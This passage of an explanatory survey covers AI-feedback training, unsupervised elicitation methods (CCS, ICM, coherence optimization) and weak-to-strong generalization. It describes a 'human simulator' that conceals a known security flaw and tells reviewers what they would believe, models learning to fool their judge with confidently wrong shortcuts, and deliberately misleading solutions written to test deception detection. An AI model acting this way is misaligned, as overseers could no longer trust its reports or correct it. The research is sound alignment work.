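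For ordinary harm, however, the general principle did better than the specific ones on 500 pairs about which four crowdworkers had agreed. A preference model trained with the general principle on a broader set of 97,706 questions even did better than one trained on human labels of helpfulness and harm. None of the general principle's nine wordings mentioned toxicity or crime, so the connection between the principle and these harms must have come from the models.

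The general principle worked well for the traits when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, but poorly when it had 52 billion or fewer. Kundu and colleagues varied the size of the preference model but used the same 175-billion-parameter judge to label its training data throughout, so this result does not mean that the judge has to be that large. The preference model's abilities evidently matter as well, although even small ones learned to recognise ordinary harm rather well. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) reports that a judge with only 13 billion parameters gave high-quality feedback under "best for humanity" if it first wrote its own answer as a reference. But that judge was a chat model, so some of its competence may have come from post-training.

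When Kundu and colleagues used the general preference model as the only source of reward, the assistant performed best after about 250 steps and then became evasive. The judge's interpretation of what is best for humanity apparently gave too little weight to answering people's questions. Adding human labels for helpfulness solved the problem, and the assistant ended up nearly as harmless as one trained with the original constitution.

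Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the interpretation to the model. The interpretation will depend on culture, language and era, and they presume that the distribution of the pretraining data determines it in some complex way. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that developers may find the resulting bias hard to detect before deployment. Specific principles give developers more control. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), in which a model grades its own answers, found that training worked significantly better when experts had written the grading criteria. A detailed standard can apparently supply something the model would not have come up with on its own.

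### Moral judgements without a written principle

In 2026, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei removed the principle as well in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Using no human labels, they asked four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to mark moral claims, such as "it is polite to quit a job without notice", as true or false. A search procedure called internal coherence maximization looked for a set of answers that did not contradict each other and that the model could easily predict from one another.

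The procedure reached at least 81% accuracy with every model on 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgements by crowdworkers. When asked directly, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B did barely better than chance, and the 70B version scored about 75%. The procedure also beat the chat versions of the models, even when their prompts included many human-labelled examples. Judged only by its direct answers, the 8B base model would have seemed to know almost nothing about these questions.

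Results on ETHICS, a benchmark divided by moral framework, varied more. On commonsense morality, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% with Llama 8B and from 67% to 96% with Mistral 7B. On utilitarian questions, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant, Llama 8B rose only from 52% to 60% and Mistral 7B from 49% to 60%, while Llama 70B reached 82%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to weigh consequences across people, which would mean the smaller models had the concepts but lacked the skill to do that weighing.

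A third test paired each of 38 human rights with each of 213 social identities, giving 8,094 statements. The base models made errors on 11.97% of them and the chat models on 9.85%, compared with 4.1% with the procedure. This result is harder to interpret because the benchmark expects the model to affirm every right for every group, so a procedure that favours mutually consistent answers could reduce errors just by making the answers uniform. Also, a model that denies that some group "has" a right may be describing the world as it is. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said that people *should* have the right.

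The experiment supports the view that base models represent common moral judgements, because the researchers obtained the answers without post-training or labels. It is weaker evidence that the models could judge unfamiliar cases. Norm Bank and ETHICS consist of public data, some of it from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, so the models may have seen the same cases in pretraining. The benchmarks' answers also reflect the judgements of particular people, such as the ETHICS annotators, who lived in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

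### Whether the judge has to be the stronger model

A model that improves through AI feedback may not be drawing on its own knowledge, because the judge may know more than the model it trains. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) studied a common recipe for open models, in which developers fine-tune a base model on answers by GPT-3.5 and then improve it with feedback from GPT-4, a stronger model. For most base models, the feedback raised the win rate against a reference model by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers instead, without any feedback, worked as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that helped little or not at all.

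Sharma and colleagues measured instruction-following, not harmlessness, and they limit their claim to cases in which AI simply replaces people in the RLHF recipe. Their objection also does not fit Constitutional AI very well, because its revised answers come from a model of the same family and its judge is a base model rather than a more advanced system.

The survey *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a judge the same size as the model being trained, or even an identical copy of it, still improved that model substantially over supervised fine-tuning. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) argues that a highly capable judge does not always give much better feedback, though the weak judge in that paper had first learned from labelled data.

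A model can improve by its own judgement if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Suppose that it writes a harmless answer with probability p, and that, given one harmless and one harmful answer, it picks the harmless one with probability a. If it writes two answers and keeps the one it prefers, the probability that this one is harmless is

p + 2p(1 − p)(a − ½)

With p = 0.6 and a = 0.8, this is 0.744. Training on the preferred answers would move the model from 60% towards 74%, without any outside knowledge. If a is ½, nothing changes, and if a is lower, the model gets worse. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, similarly describes RLAIF with a self-judge as bringing what a model writes into line with how it evaluates writing.

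The learner's base model matters too. Sharma and colleagues trained two models of similar size, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, each on preferences between its own answers, then swapped the two sets. Llama had a win rate of 45.0% with its own set and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral had a win rate of 71.1% with its own set and 68.5% with Llama's. The judge was the same, so most of the difference must come from what each base model could learn from the feedback.

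### When the judge's concept of harm is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says RLAIF replaces the probability that people prefer one answer to another with the probability that a model does. Any bias in the model becomes part of the training objective. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls human feedback "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias", because a model's judgments are consistent even if its standard is flawed.

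Random and systematic errors by the judge can have the same overall effect after one round of training but different effects after many. Take the model that writes harmless answers 60% of the time and a judge that is right in 80% of comparisons. If the judge's errors are random, the first round raises the harmless rate to 74.4%, and repeated rounds bring it close to 100% on every kind of prompt. If the judge is always right on four fifths of the prompts and always wrong on the rest, perhaps because it rates answers with a medical tone as safe, the first round also gives 74.4% overall. But after many rounds the model is harmless on those four fifths and harmful every time on the remaining fifth, where most of its answers used to be harmless.

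Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to elicit errors that the judge rarely made before training. Kenton and colleagues describe a puzzle about the order in which a secretary types letters. Late in a training run without a critic, the model used an unsound shortcut to reach a wrong answer and presented it confidently, and the judge accepted it. Because this was a mathematics problem, anyone with the correct answer could see the mistake.

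If a judge's standard of harm is mistaken, the error may show only in the style of the answers. Bai and colleagues found that training their assistant for too long could make it too harsh, or make it add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve. The rewritten principles corrected the judge only because people had read the answers and recognised the problem. None of these studies tested how far a well-written constitution could correct a judge that had deliberately been given a wrong concept of harm. A judge that starts from the same pretrained model as the assistant may also share its blind spots.

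## Eliciting knowledge without labels

Constitutional AI still needs people to write down a principle. Some methods try to avoid both principles and labels by searching for the answers that fit together best according to the model. Alizadeh and colleagues used one such method, internal coherence maximization, to get moral judgements out of base models. Because nobody tells the model which answers are right, any accuracy these methods reach must come almost entirely from the model, which for a base model means from pretraining.

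### Direct translators and human simulators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Suppose a model has written a payment system and represents, somewhere in its activations, that one function lets any customer read another customer's account. A developer asks whether the system is secure. A direct translator reports what the model represents and answers no, while a human simulator reports what a reviewer would conclude and answers yes if the reviewer would miss the flaw.

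A human simulator fits a reviewer's mistakes better than a direct translator does, but removing those mistakes from the labels does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer discards every question the reviewer might have gotten wrong and keeps 1,000 whose labels are certainly correct. The direct translator gets all 1,000 right, but so does the human simulator, because the reviewer's answers to these questions are true. The developer therefore can't tell from the labels which of the two training has produced, and the difference appears only later, on questions that nobody can check.

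Something other than the labels must therefore favour the direct translator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training the model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is each time, so that developers can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. Another option is to use a property that truth has and most other concepts lack.

### Contrast-consistent search

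Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt took this second route in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They chose the property that a claim and its denial cannot both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair, such as "Is Lisbon in Portugal? Yes" and "Is Lisbon in Portugal? No". It runs both through the model and records the activations at the last word, without asking the model for an answer. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that what remains should not simply reflect which word came last. A linear probe converts the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all pairs of

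(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when one of them is zero, and it stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both has 1.45.

Across ten language datasets, CCS was more accurate than asking the model directly. But swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so the method can separate the claims into two groups but cannot determine which group is true. The usual evaluation uses whichever assignment gives the higher accuracy on the test labels. This takes very little information from the labels, but it means CCS can never score below 50%.

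A more serious weakness is that many features besides truth take opposite values in the two versions of a question. If the prompt mentions that a character thinks Lisbon is in Spain, the feature "what this character would say" also satisfies the loss perfectly. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2023, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

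Burns also guessed that current models may represent only something like "what a person would say is true", in which case CCS could work as intended and still find a human simulator. He expected models that know things people don't to represent their own view as well. Questions that no person can answer might then distinguish the two views, since the human view should be near 50/50 and the model's own view should be confident. This assumes that the model connects its knowledge to sentences in a human language. Burns was less sure of that, and gave the example of MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman concepts have no link to language.

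### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, put more weight on how answers to different questions support each other. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) assigns labels to a whole set of examples, then fine-tunes the model on those labels or puts them into its prompt. It looks for the labelled set D with the highest score

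U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. For each example, the base model receives all the other examples with their labels and gives a probability for that example's label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, so it is high when the labels seem to follow one pattern the model can recognise. I(D) counts logical contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The constant α sets the balance between the two and usually starts at 50.

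Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. One is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and another is the reverse. The other two compare cheating on a program's tests with writing correct code in the same way. Suppose the labels favour honesty and correct code, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when it has the other three. P(D) is then 4 ln 0.9, or −0.42, there are no contradictions, and U is about −21. Labels that favour honesty and cheating are also free of contradictions, but they are hard to predict from one another. If each gets a probability of 0.2, U falls to about −322.

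If all four claims are instead labelled "True", the pattern is so simple that the model might give each label a probability of 0.95, for a total of −10.3. Both pairs contradict each other, and because I(D) counts each pair in both orders, the penalty is 4. U is then about −14, better than for the sensible labels. These probabilities are invented, but Wen and colleagues found that maximising U alone left many contradictions. To repair them, their search lists the consistent ways to label a contradictory pair and chooses the one with the best score.

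The search starts by assigning random labels to a few examples, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. If U rises, the search keeps the new labels. If U falls, it keeps them with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in U. The "temperature" T starts at 10 and falls with the step number n as 10/(1 + 0.99 ln n), to a minimum of 0.01. At the first step, a change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept; by the thousandth, the chance is 2%. Accepting some changes that lower U lets the search escape from bad early labels. When Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

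### What the method recovered

The main tests used base models from the Llama 3 family. The models had to judge whether solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) were right or wrong. They also had to pick the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca) and tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy with a direct prompt, with CCS, and after fine-tuning on labels from the chat model GPT-4o, from ICM, or from the dataset itself.

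| Task | Direct prompt | CCS | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels | Dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | – | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

For Alpaca, one crowdworker labelled each example in the dataset, and the test answers came from a majority of four, so ICM beat ordinary human labelling there. Wen and colleagues write that they at first thought the results were too good to be true. They reran the experiment on files without labels, and one of them replicated it with separate code on another base model.

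To test whether these models tolerate bad labels so well that any roughly correct set would do, Wen and colleagues made sets of labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had random errors. These worked substantially worse. They suspect that ICM's labels agree better with the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes will tend to fall where the model's concept differs from the one people have in mind.

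The first three tasks do little to settle Burns's worry. A model that simulated a well-informed person would also do well on TruthfulQA, since people wrote the correct answers. The blog task is more informative, because people are bad at it. Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs with about 60% accuracy, against about 80% for the method, so the model was not just reporting what annotators would say. But this case is favourable because pretraining text includes much writing whose authors reveal their gender, and a model that learns how gender relates to writing predicts their text better, even if no reader has ever noticed the relationship. This doesn't show that a model will also represent whether a new proof is valid when nothing in its training text depended on the answer.

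Data contamination could also explain part of the results, since the benchmarks are public and Llama's pretraining data has not been released. Wen and colleagues respond that direct prompts did little better than guessing and that they had changed the format of the questions. They add that they applied the method to Anthropic's own training data, which was not in the pretraining data of the model they used, Claude 4 Sonnet.

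In that experiment, the task description was "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of replies using a variant of ICM that handles long texts by fine-tuning on some of the labels and relabelling the rest. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model that had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels. A reward model for the larger Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants equal scores on average, but scored the one trained without human labels higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

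On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the reward model trained with ICM on 5,000 pairs averaged 79%. It beat a Sonnet reward model trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels. The difference was clearest on two hard parts of the test, where most of the reward models scored close to chance but the one with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Good human labels evidently supplied something there that the search did not find in the base model. Wen and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since a model's latent abilities limit what any such method can achieve.

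### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the word "sun". That poem was always the right choice, but the model, Llama 70B, was told only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing.

The model had the relevant knowledge, since a language model of this size can easily detect the word "sun" in a poem. But nothing singled out this feature from the hundreds in which two poems may differ. The instruction referred to quality, and the model's concept of quality is unrelated to the sun.

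A few true labels would have been enough to identify the intended rule. If each label ruled out half of the remaining rival rules, 20 labels would almost certainly eliminate 1,000 rivals. Without labels, the choice depends on which rule is most salient to the model. The score U can't be used to detect a wrong choice, because it doesn't measure what the person wanted.

Much of what developers want from a model is partly a matter of private preference. Whether an answer is harmful is probably a salient question for the model, but whether a particular company wants its assistant to discuss drug doses is closer to a private preference. Wen and colleagues therefore keep people in the process. They suggest that people write a constitution, then use ICM to label which reply follows it better, and check that the model interprets the principles as intended.

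### Three stress tests

Canavan and colleagues tested whether truth, which is hardly an arbitrary preference, is salient enough to avoid this problem under less convenient conditions than the usual benchmarks provide. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. This method needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. They also tested CCS, other probes, and easy-to-hard generalization, which trains a probe with true labels on an easy task (here, comparing the size of numbers) in the hope that it will transfer to a hard one.

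The first problem they studied was a feature more salient than truth. The model had to say which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, after a remark attributing one of the answers, chosen at random, to a professor. For most methods, accuracy dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation such as exclamation marks to one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and altering the tense changed it by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation.

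The results on political statements were worse. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched its political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes taken from the main directions of variation in the activations. When the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

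Real data may also contain very few examples of one kind. Someone looking for malicious code, for example, will mostly have harmless code to learn from. In one dataset, an AI agent ran sequences of ten computer commands, and in the malicious ones it downloaded and executed dummy malware. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so that guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded 0.75 except easy-to-hard generalization, which reached 0.87 with Llama 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Labels about the size of numbers were apparently enough to point the larger model towards a concept it could apply to malware.

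A simplified calculation shows why imbalance should hurt CCS. Suppose the activation of a claim's "Yes" version shifts by +t when the claim is true and by −t when it is false. If a share q of the claims is true, the average shift is (2q − 1)t, which CCS subtracts. The remaining variance is 4q(1 − q)t². This is the full t² at q = 0.5, about 4% of that at q = 0.99, and zero at q = 1, where the probe has nothing left to find. As this predicts, CCS did significantly worse on mathematics when every training solution was correct. The calculation predicts the same harm when every training solution is *incorrect*, but in that case CCS did as well as with balanced data or better. Canavan and colleagues call this result surprising and do not have an explanation.

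Finally, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, such as the claim that the right to bear arms should count as part of personal liberty. A good method would give the mathematics solutions very high or very low truth scores and leave the political claims in the middle. The researchers measured the share of the variance in all the scores that came from differences among the mathematics scores. This share is close to 100% in the ideal case and 50% if the method treats both kinds of claim alike. Every method without labels for the task stayed below 60%, although some separated right from wrong mathematics well. If the two kinds of claim have the same average score, a share below 60% means that the variance of the political scores is more than two thirds that of the mathematics scores.

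In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add that bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all politically liberal answers as correct. This labelling is coherent, and a model could easily have picked it up from its training text. Some other methods learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead, which is partly an artefact of the odd mixture of questions.

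Neither combining several probes nor adding labels from an easy task to CCS reliably solved these problems. The failures would also be hard to notice, because people would use such methods on questions where they have no answers to compare with. The experiments don't rule out that ICM itself would do better, and the largest model tested was Llama 70B. But they make good benchmark results weaker evidence that these methods find truth.

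### Supervision from the pretrained prior

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. According to this theory, they need no outside supervision because the supervision is already in the pretrained prior, meaning the probabilities that the model gives to answers before any further training.

They define the coherence χ of a set of answers by taking the questions in some order and having the model give each answer a probability conditional on the answers before it. The sum of the base-2 logarithms of these probabilities is χ, so −χ is the number of bits needed to write down all the answers in a code built from the model. ICM's measure of predictability is closely related but conditions each label on all the others, not only on those before it.

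In their example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The rest choose mustard or something else for burgers and ketchup or something else for fries, with 17.5% of people choosing each of the four combinations. For burgers alone, mustard (35%) is more popular than mayonnaise (30%). But the most probable pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, at 1.74 bits of surprisal, compared with 2.51 bits for mustard and ketchup. The most coherent set of answers can therefore differ from the answers the model would give to each question separately.

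To connect coherence with accuracy, Qiu and colleagues consider a learner that has N labelled examples and chooses the answers with the best trade-off between fitting these labels and being coherent. If the correct answers to all the questions take B bits to write down under the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ

accuracy ≥ 1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N), where G = 2B + log₂ e

B plays the same role here as the number of candidate concepts in the earlier bound on labels, so a better prior, which lowers B, replaces many labels. With N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the learner is guaranteed an accuracy of about 80% if pretraining has made the correct answers so predictable that they take only 100 bits. If they take 1,000 bits, the guarantee drops to about 37%.

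It does not replace all the labels, however. When B is 100, the guarantee disappears at 411 labels or fewer, and CCS and ICM use none. Qiu and colleagues respond that the pretraining data already acted as the labelled examples, so optimising coherence under a pretrained prior amounts to optimising both terms. They support this conjecture with a heuristic argument, not a proof.

Qiu and colleagues prove that a related lower bound on accuracy is highest when the prior is as close as possible to the distribution that generates the correct answers. They consider a pretrained model the closest approximation available. They note that this result concerns the worst case, and that they haven't compared coherence with other ways of choosing between answers. Another problem is that pretraining text is a sample of what people write, not of correct answers, so a common misconception that fits well with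 other things people write may take fewer bits to encode than the truth. Qiu and colleagues accept that if the truth is less coherent under the prior than an average set of answers, the method may settle on something coherent but false.

### Experiments with different priors

If the supervision comes from the prior, changing the prior should change the results. Qiu and colleagues compared three kinds of prior, using base models from the Qwen3 family, chat models, and models trained by reinforcement learning to reason. They had eight other language models answer open-ended research questions and calculated how coherent each one's answers were under each prior. Then they checked whether the models with more coherent answers also ranked higher on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Small priors of all three kinds performed similarly. As the priors grew, agreement between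 the two rankings improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models.

This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the useful signal and that training on human preferences can obscure it. But eight models is a small sample, and LMArena votes measure what people like, which is a poor substitute for truth here. Qiu and colleagues also varied only what came after pretraining, so the comparison can't show the effect of a better or worse pretraining corpus.

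In another experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to applied mathematics problems, and a model with just 0.6 billion parameters assessed them. The small model assigned higher probability to the misleading solutions when it assessed each one separately. But when it assessed several solutions to related problems together, the honest ones supported each other better. A judge can apparently use coherence to detect deception even when it is far too weak to follow the mathematics. However, GPT-5 was asked to write the misleading solutions and had not been trained to get past such a test.

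Qiu and colleagues then used coherence to improve answers through Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer based on the current answers to the others. With a small Llama chat model, accuracy on 100 mathematics problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. The model's developer reports that the model scores 44.4% under a different test format, so the procedure may have done little more than recover an ability the model already had.

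Coherence can also increase without any gain in accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, and resampled the answers for 2,048 rounds. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, with photosynthesis described as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and the experiment measured style, not correctness. Still, it shows that the most coherent set of answers may have only a tone of voice in common.

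### Debate without a judge

Qiu and colleagues claim that their theory also covers debate, which they call an exact instance of coherence optimization. In their version, one side is asked why a claim is correct and the other why it is incorrect. Each side repeatedly samples a new argument given the other's current one. The result follows almost by definition, because they define debate as Gibbs sampling with two questions.

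If the synchronous procedure in their proposition means that both sides draw new arguments at the same moment, each responds to an argument the other has just replaced. Taking turns avoids this. With the sauces, someone who starts with mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup on fries, and redraws both at once, would next draw mustard or something else for burgers (to go with the ketchup) and mayonnaise for fries (to go with the mayonnaise). The new pair fits together no better than the old one, and the same thing happens at every step.

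More importantly, this version has no judge and no reward for winning, unlike the game that Irving and colleagues proposed. Without a verdict, two arguments can fit together, and each can answer the other's objections in advance, without settling whether the claim is true. Neither side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues provided that incentive by rewarding a critic for turning the judge against a bad solution. Their judge was also a language model, so its votes drew on pretraining too. But it was a different model from the one being trained, and its votes changed what that model learned. The coherence of the debaters' own prior cannot explain that part of the result.

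## Weak-to-strong generalization: imperfect labels for a stronger model

Without labels, a model may settle on a concept that nobody intended, as in the task about poems and the sun. Weak-to-strong generalization uses labels from a weak supervisor, some of which are wrong. The labels have to be good enough to show a stronger model which concept the supervisor means. The model may then apply that concept more accurately than the supervisor can. Wen and colleagues regard unsupervised elicitation as a special case of this approach in which developers ignore the weak labels.

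Burns and colleagues introduced the approach at OpenAI in 2023. Nobody could yet study how people would supervise a superhuman model, so the team had a small language model stand in for the people and supervise a large one, which stood in for the superhuman model.

### The experiment

Most of the tasks have two possible answers. For example, a model reads a science question with a proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct. For each of these tasks, Burns and colleagues went through the following steps:

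1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels for half of the data. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They had it label the other half. These weak labels are probabilities, such as 0.7 for "correct".
3. They fine-tuned a large base model on the weak labels. This model is the strong student.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling.
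5. They tested all three models on new questions with true labels.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on true labels. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gain. If the supervisor scores 88%, the student 89% and the ceiling 90%, the PGR is also 0.5.

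The student's training loss is lowest when it reproduces the weak labels, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data this should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. They still expected the student to outperform its supervisor because they assumed that the student already had the knowledge it needed.

The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, compares pretraining to a prior. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rule than for the true one, but the student starts with a strong prior towards the true rule. Suppose that pretraining has made the true rule 1,000 times as probable as the flawed one, and that the student treats each label as 90% reliable. Both rules predict the same label where the supervisor is right, so only its mistakes shift the odds, and each mistaken label is nine times as probable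 under the flawed rule. If one label in ten is wrong, 30 labels contain about three mistakes, which shift the odds by a factor of 9³ = 729 and leave the true rule more probable. With 40 labels, there are about four mistakes, and the factor of 9⁴ = 6,561 makes the flawed rule more probable.

Burns and colleagues saw a similar pattern in neural networks, although these don't calculate such odds. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

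### Results on language, chess and chat

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2. Larger students generally recovered more than smaller ones. The tests used 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment.

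In the chess task, the model predicted the best move in a puzzle. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so the labels had hidden an ability the model had gained in pretraining. Using smaller steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, improved results in chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none in the third setting, reward modelling.

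In the reward modelling task, the model predicted which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, using data from the training of ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the most similar to how developers train assistants, and Burns and colleagues take the results as evidence that RLHF without further improvements will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They could not explain why the students did so much worse here than on the language tasks.

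EleutherAI used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. The student beat the supervisor on all 21 language datasets where the models' scores left room for a difference.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues made the largest improvement on the language tasks by adding a second term to the loss:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is correct, f_w is the weak label, and f̂ is the student's current prediction converted to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as f moves away from its target. The formula is equivalent to training the student on the blended label (1 − α)f_w + αf̂.

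If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the weak label is 0.3, ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.75, the highest value used for the largest students, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which is close to the student's original 0.8. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, presumably so that the weak labels can establish what the task is before the student's own predictions gain influence.

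This "confidence loss" helps only if the student's confident disagreements are usually right. When the 0.8 comes from something the model learned in pretraining, the extra term protects that knowledge from the supervisor's mistake, but it can also make the model more confident in a wrong guess. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, while for smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary training. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

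EleutherAI later tested the confidence loss on small models and found much less benefit. It beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect at about that size, so the results are consistent. When a larger student disagrees with the weak labels, its own predictions are more likely to be correct. That would explain why the loss helps larger students more, although nobody in these studies varied knowledge separately from size.

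### More text about the task

For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations. The text included every reply, even the ones people had ranked worst, but not the rankings. They then fine-tuned the student on weak labels as before. The added step raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training.

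Text without rankings does not state which reply is better. The proposed explanation for why training on it helps is that the training makes the relevant concepts more salient, so the model can learn them more easily from weak labels. This explanation draws on an earlier finding that a language model trained on online reviews comes to represent sentiment very clearly, although nobody labels the reviews as positive or negative. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a related theoretical explanation, in which the extra training focuses the model on the kind of input that matters for the task.

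However, people or stronger models may have written some of the replies. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the student could have learned what a good reply looks like from these replies. The experiment can't separate this from a gain in salience.

Fine-tuning the model on weak labels also made the true concept easier to find in its representations, even though some of those labels were wrong. A linear probe trained with true labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on the fine-tuned one. Developers without true labels couldn't train such a probe, but the clearer representation might help them find the concept by some other method.

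### Imitation saliency

Burns and colleagues have two reservations about their analogy. One is that superhuman models may imitate their supervisors much more easily than the students in these experiments did. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human text, so training on human labels may just produce a human simulator.

The students had no such advantage in imitating their supervisors, because they had not been pretrained to imitate small language models. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that developers using human supervisors may get worse results than they did.

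They tested how much this matters by making the mistakes easier to copy. In one experiment, the supervisor was a linear probe that used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student improved substantially.

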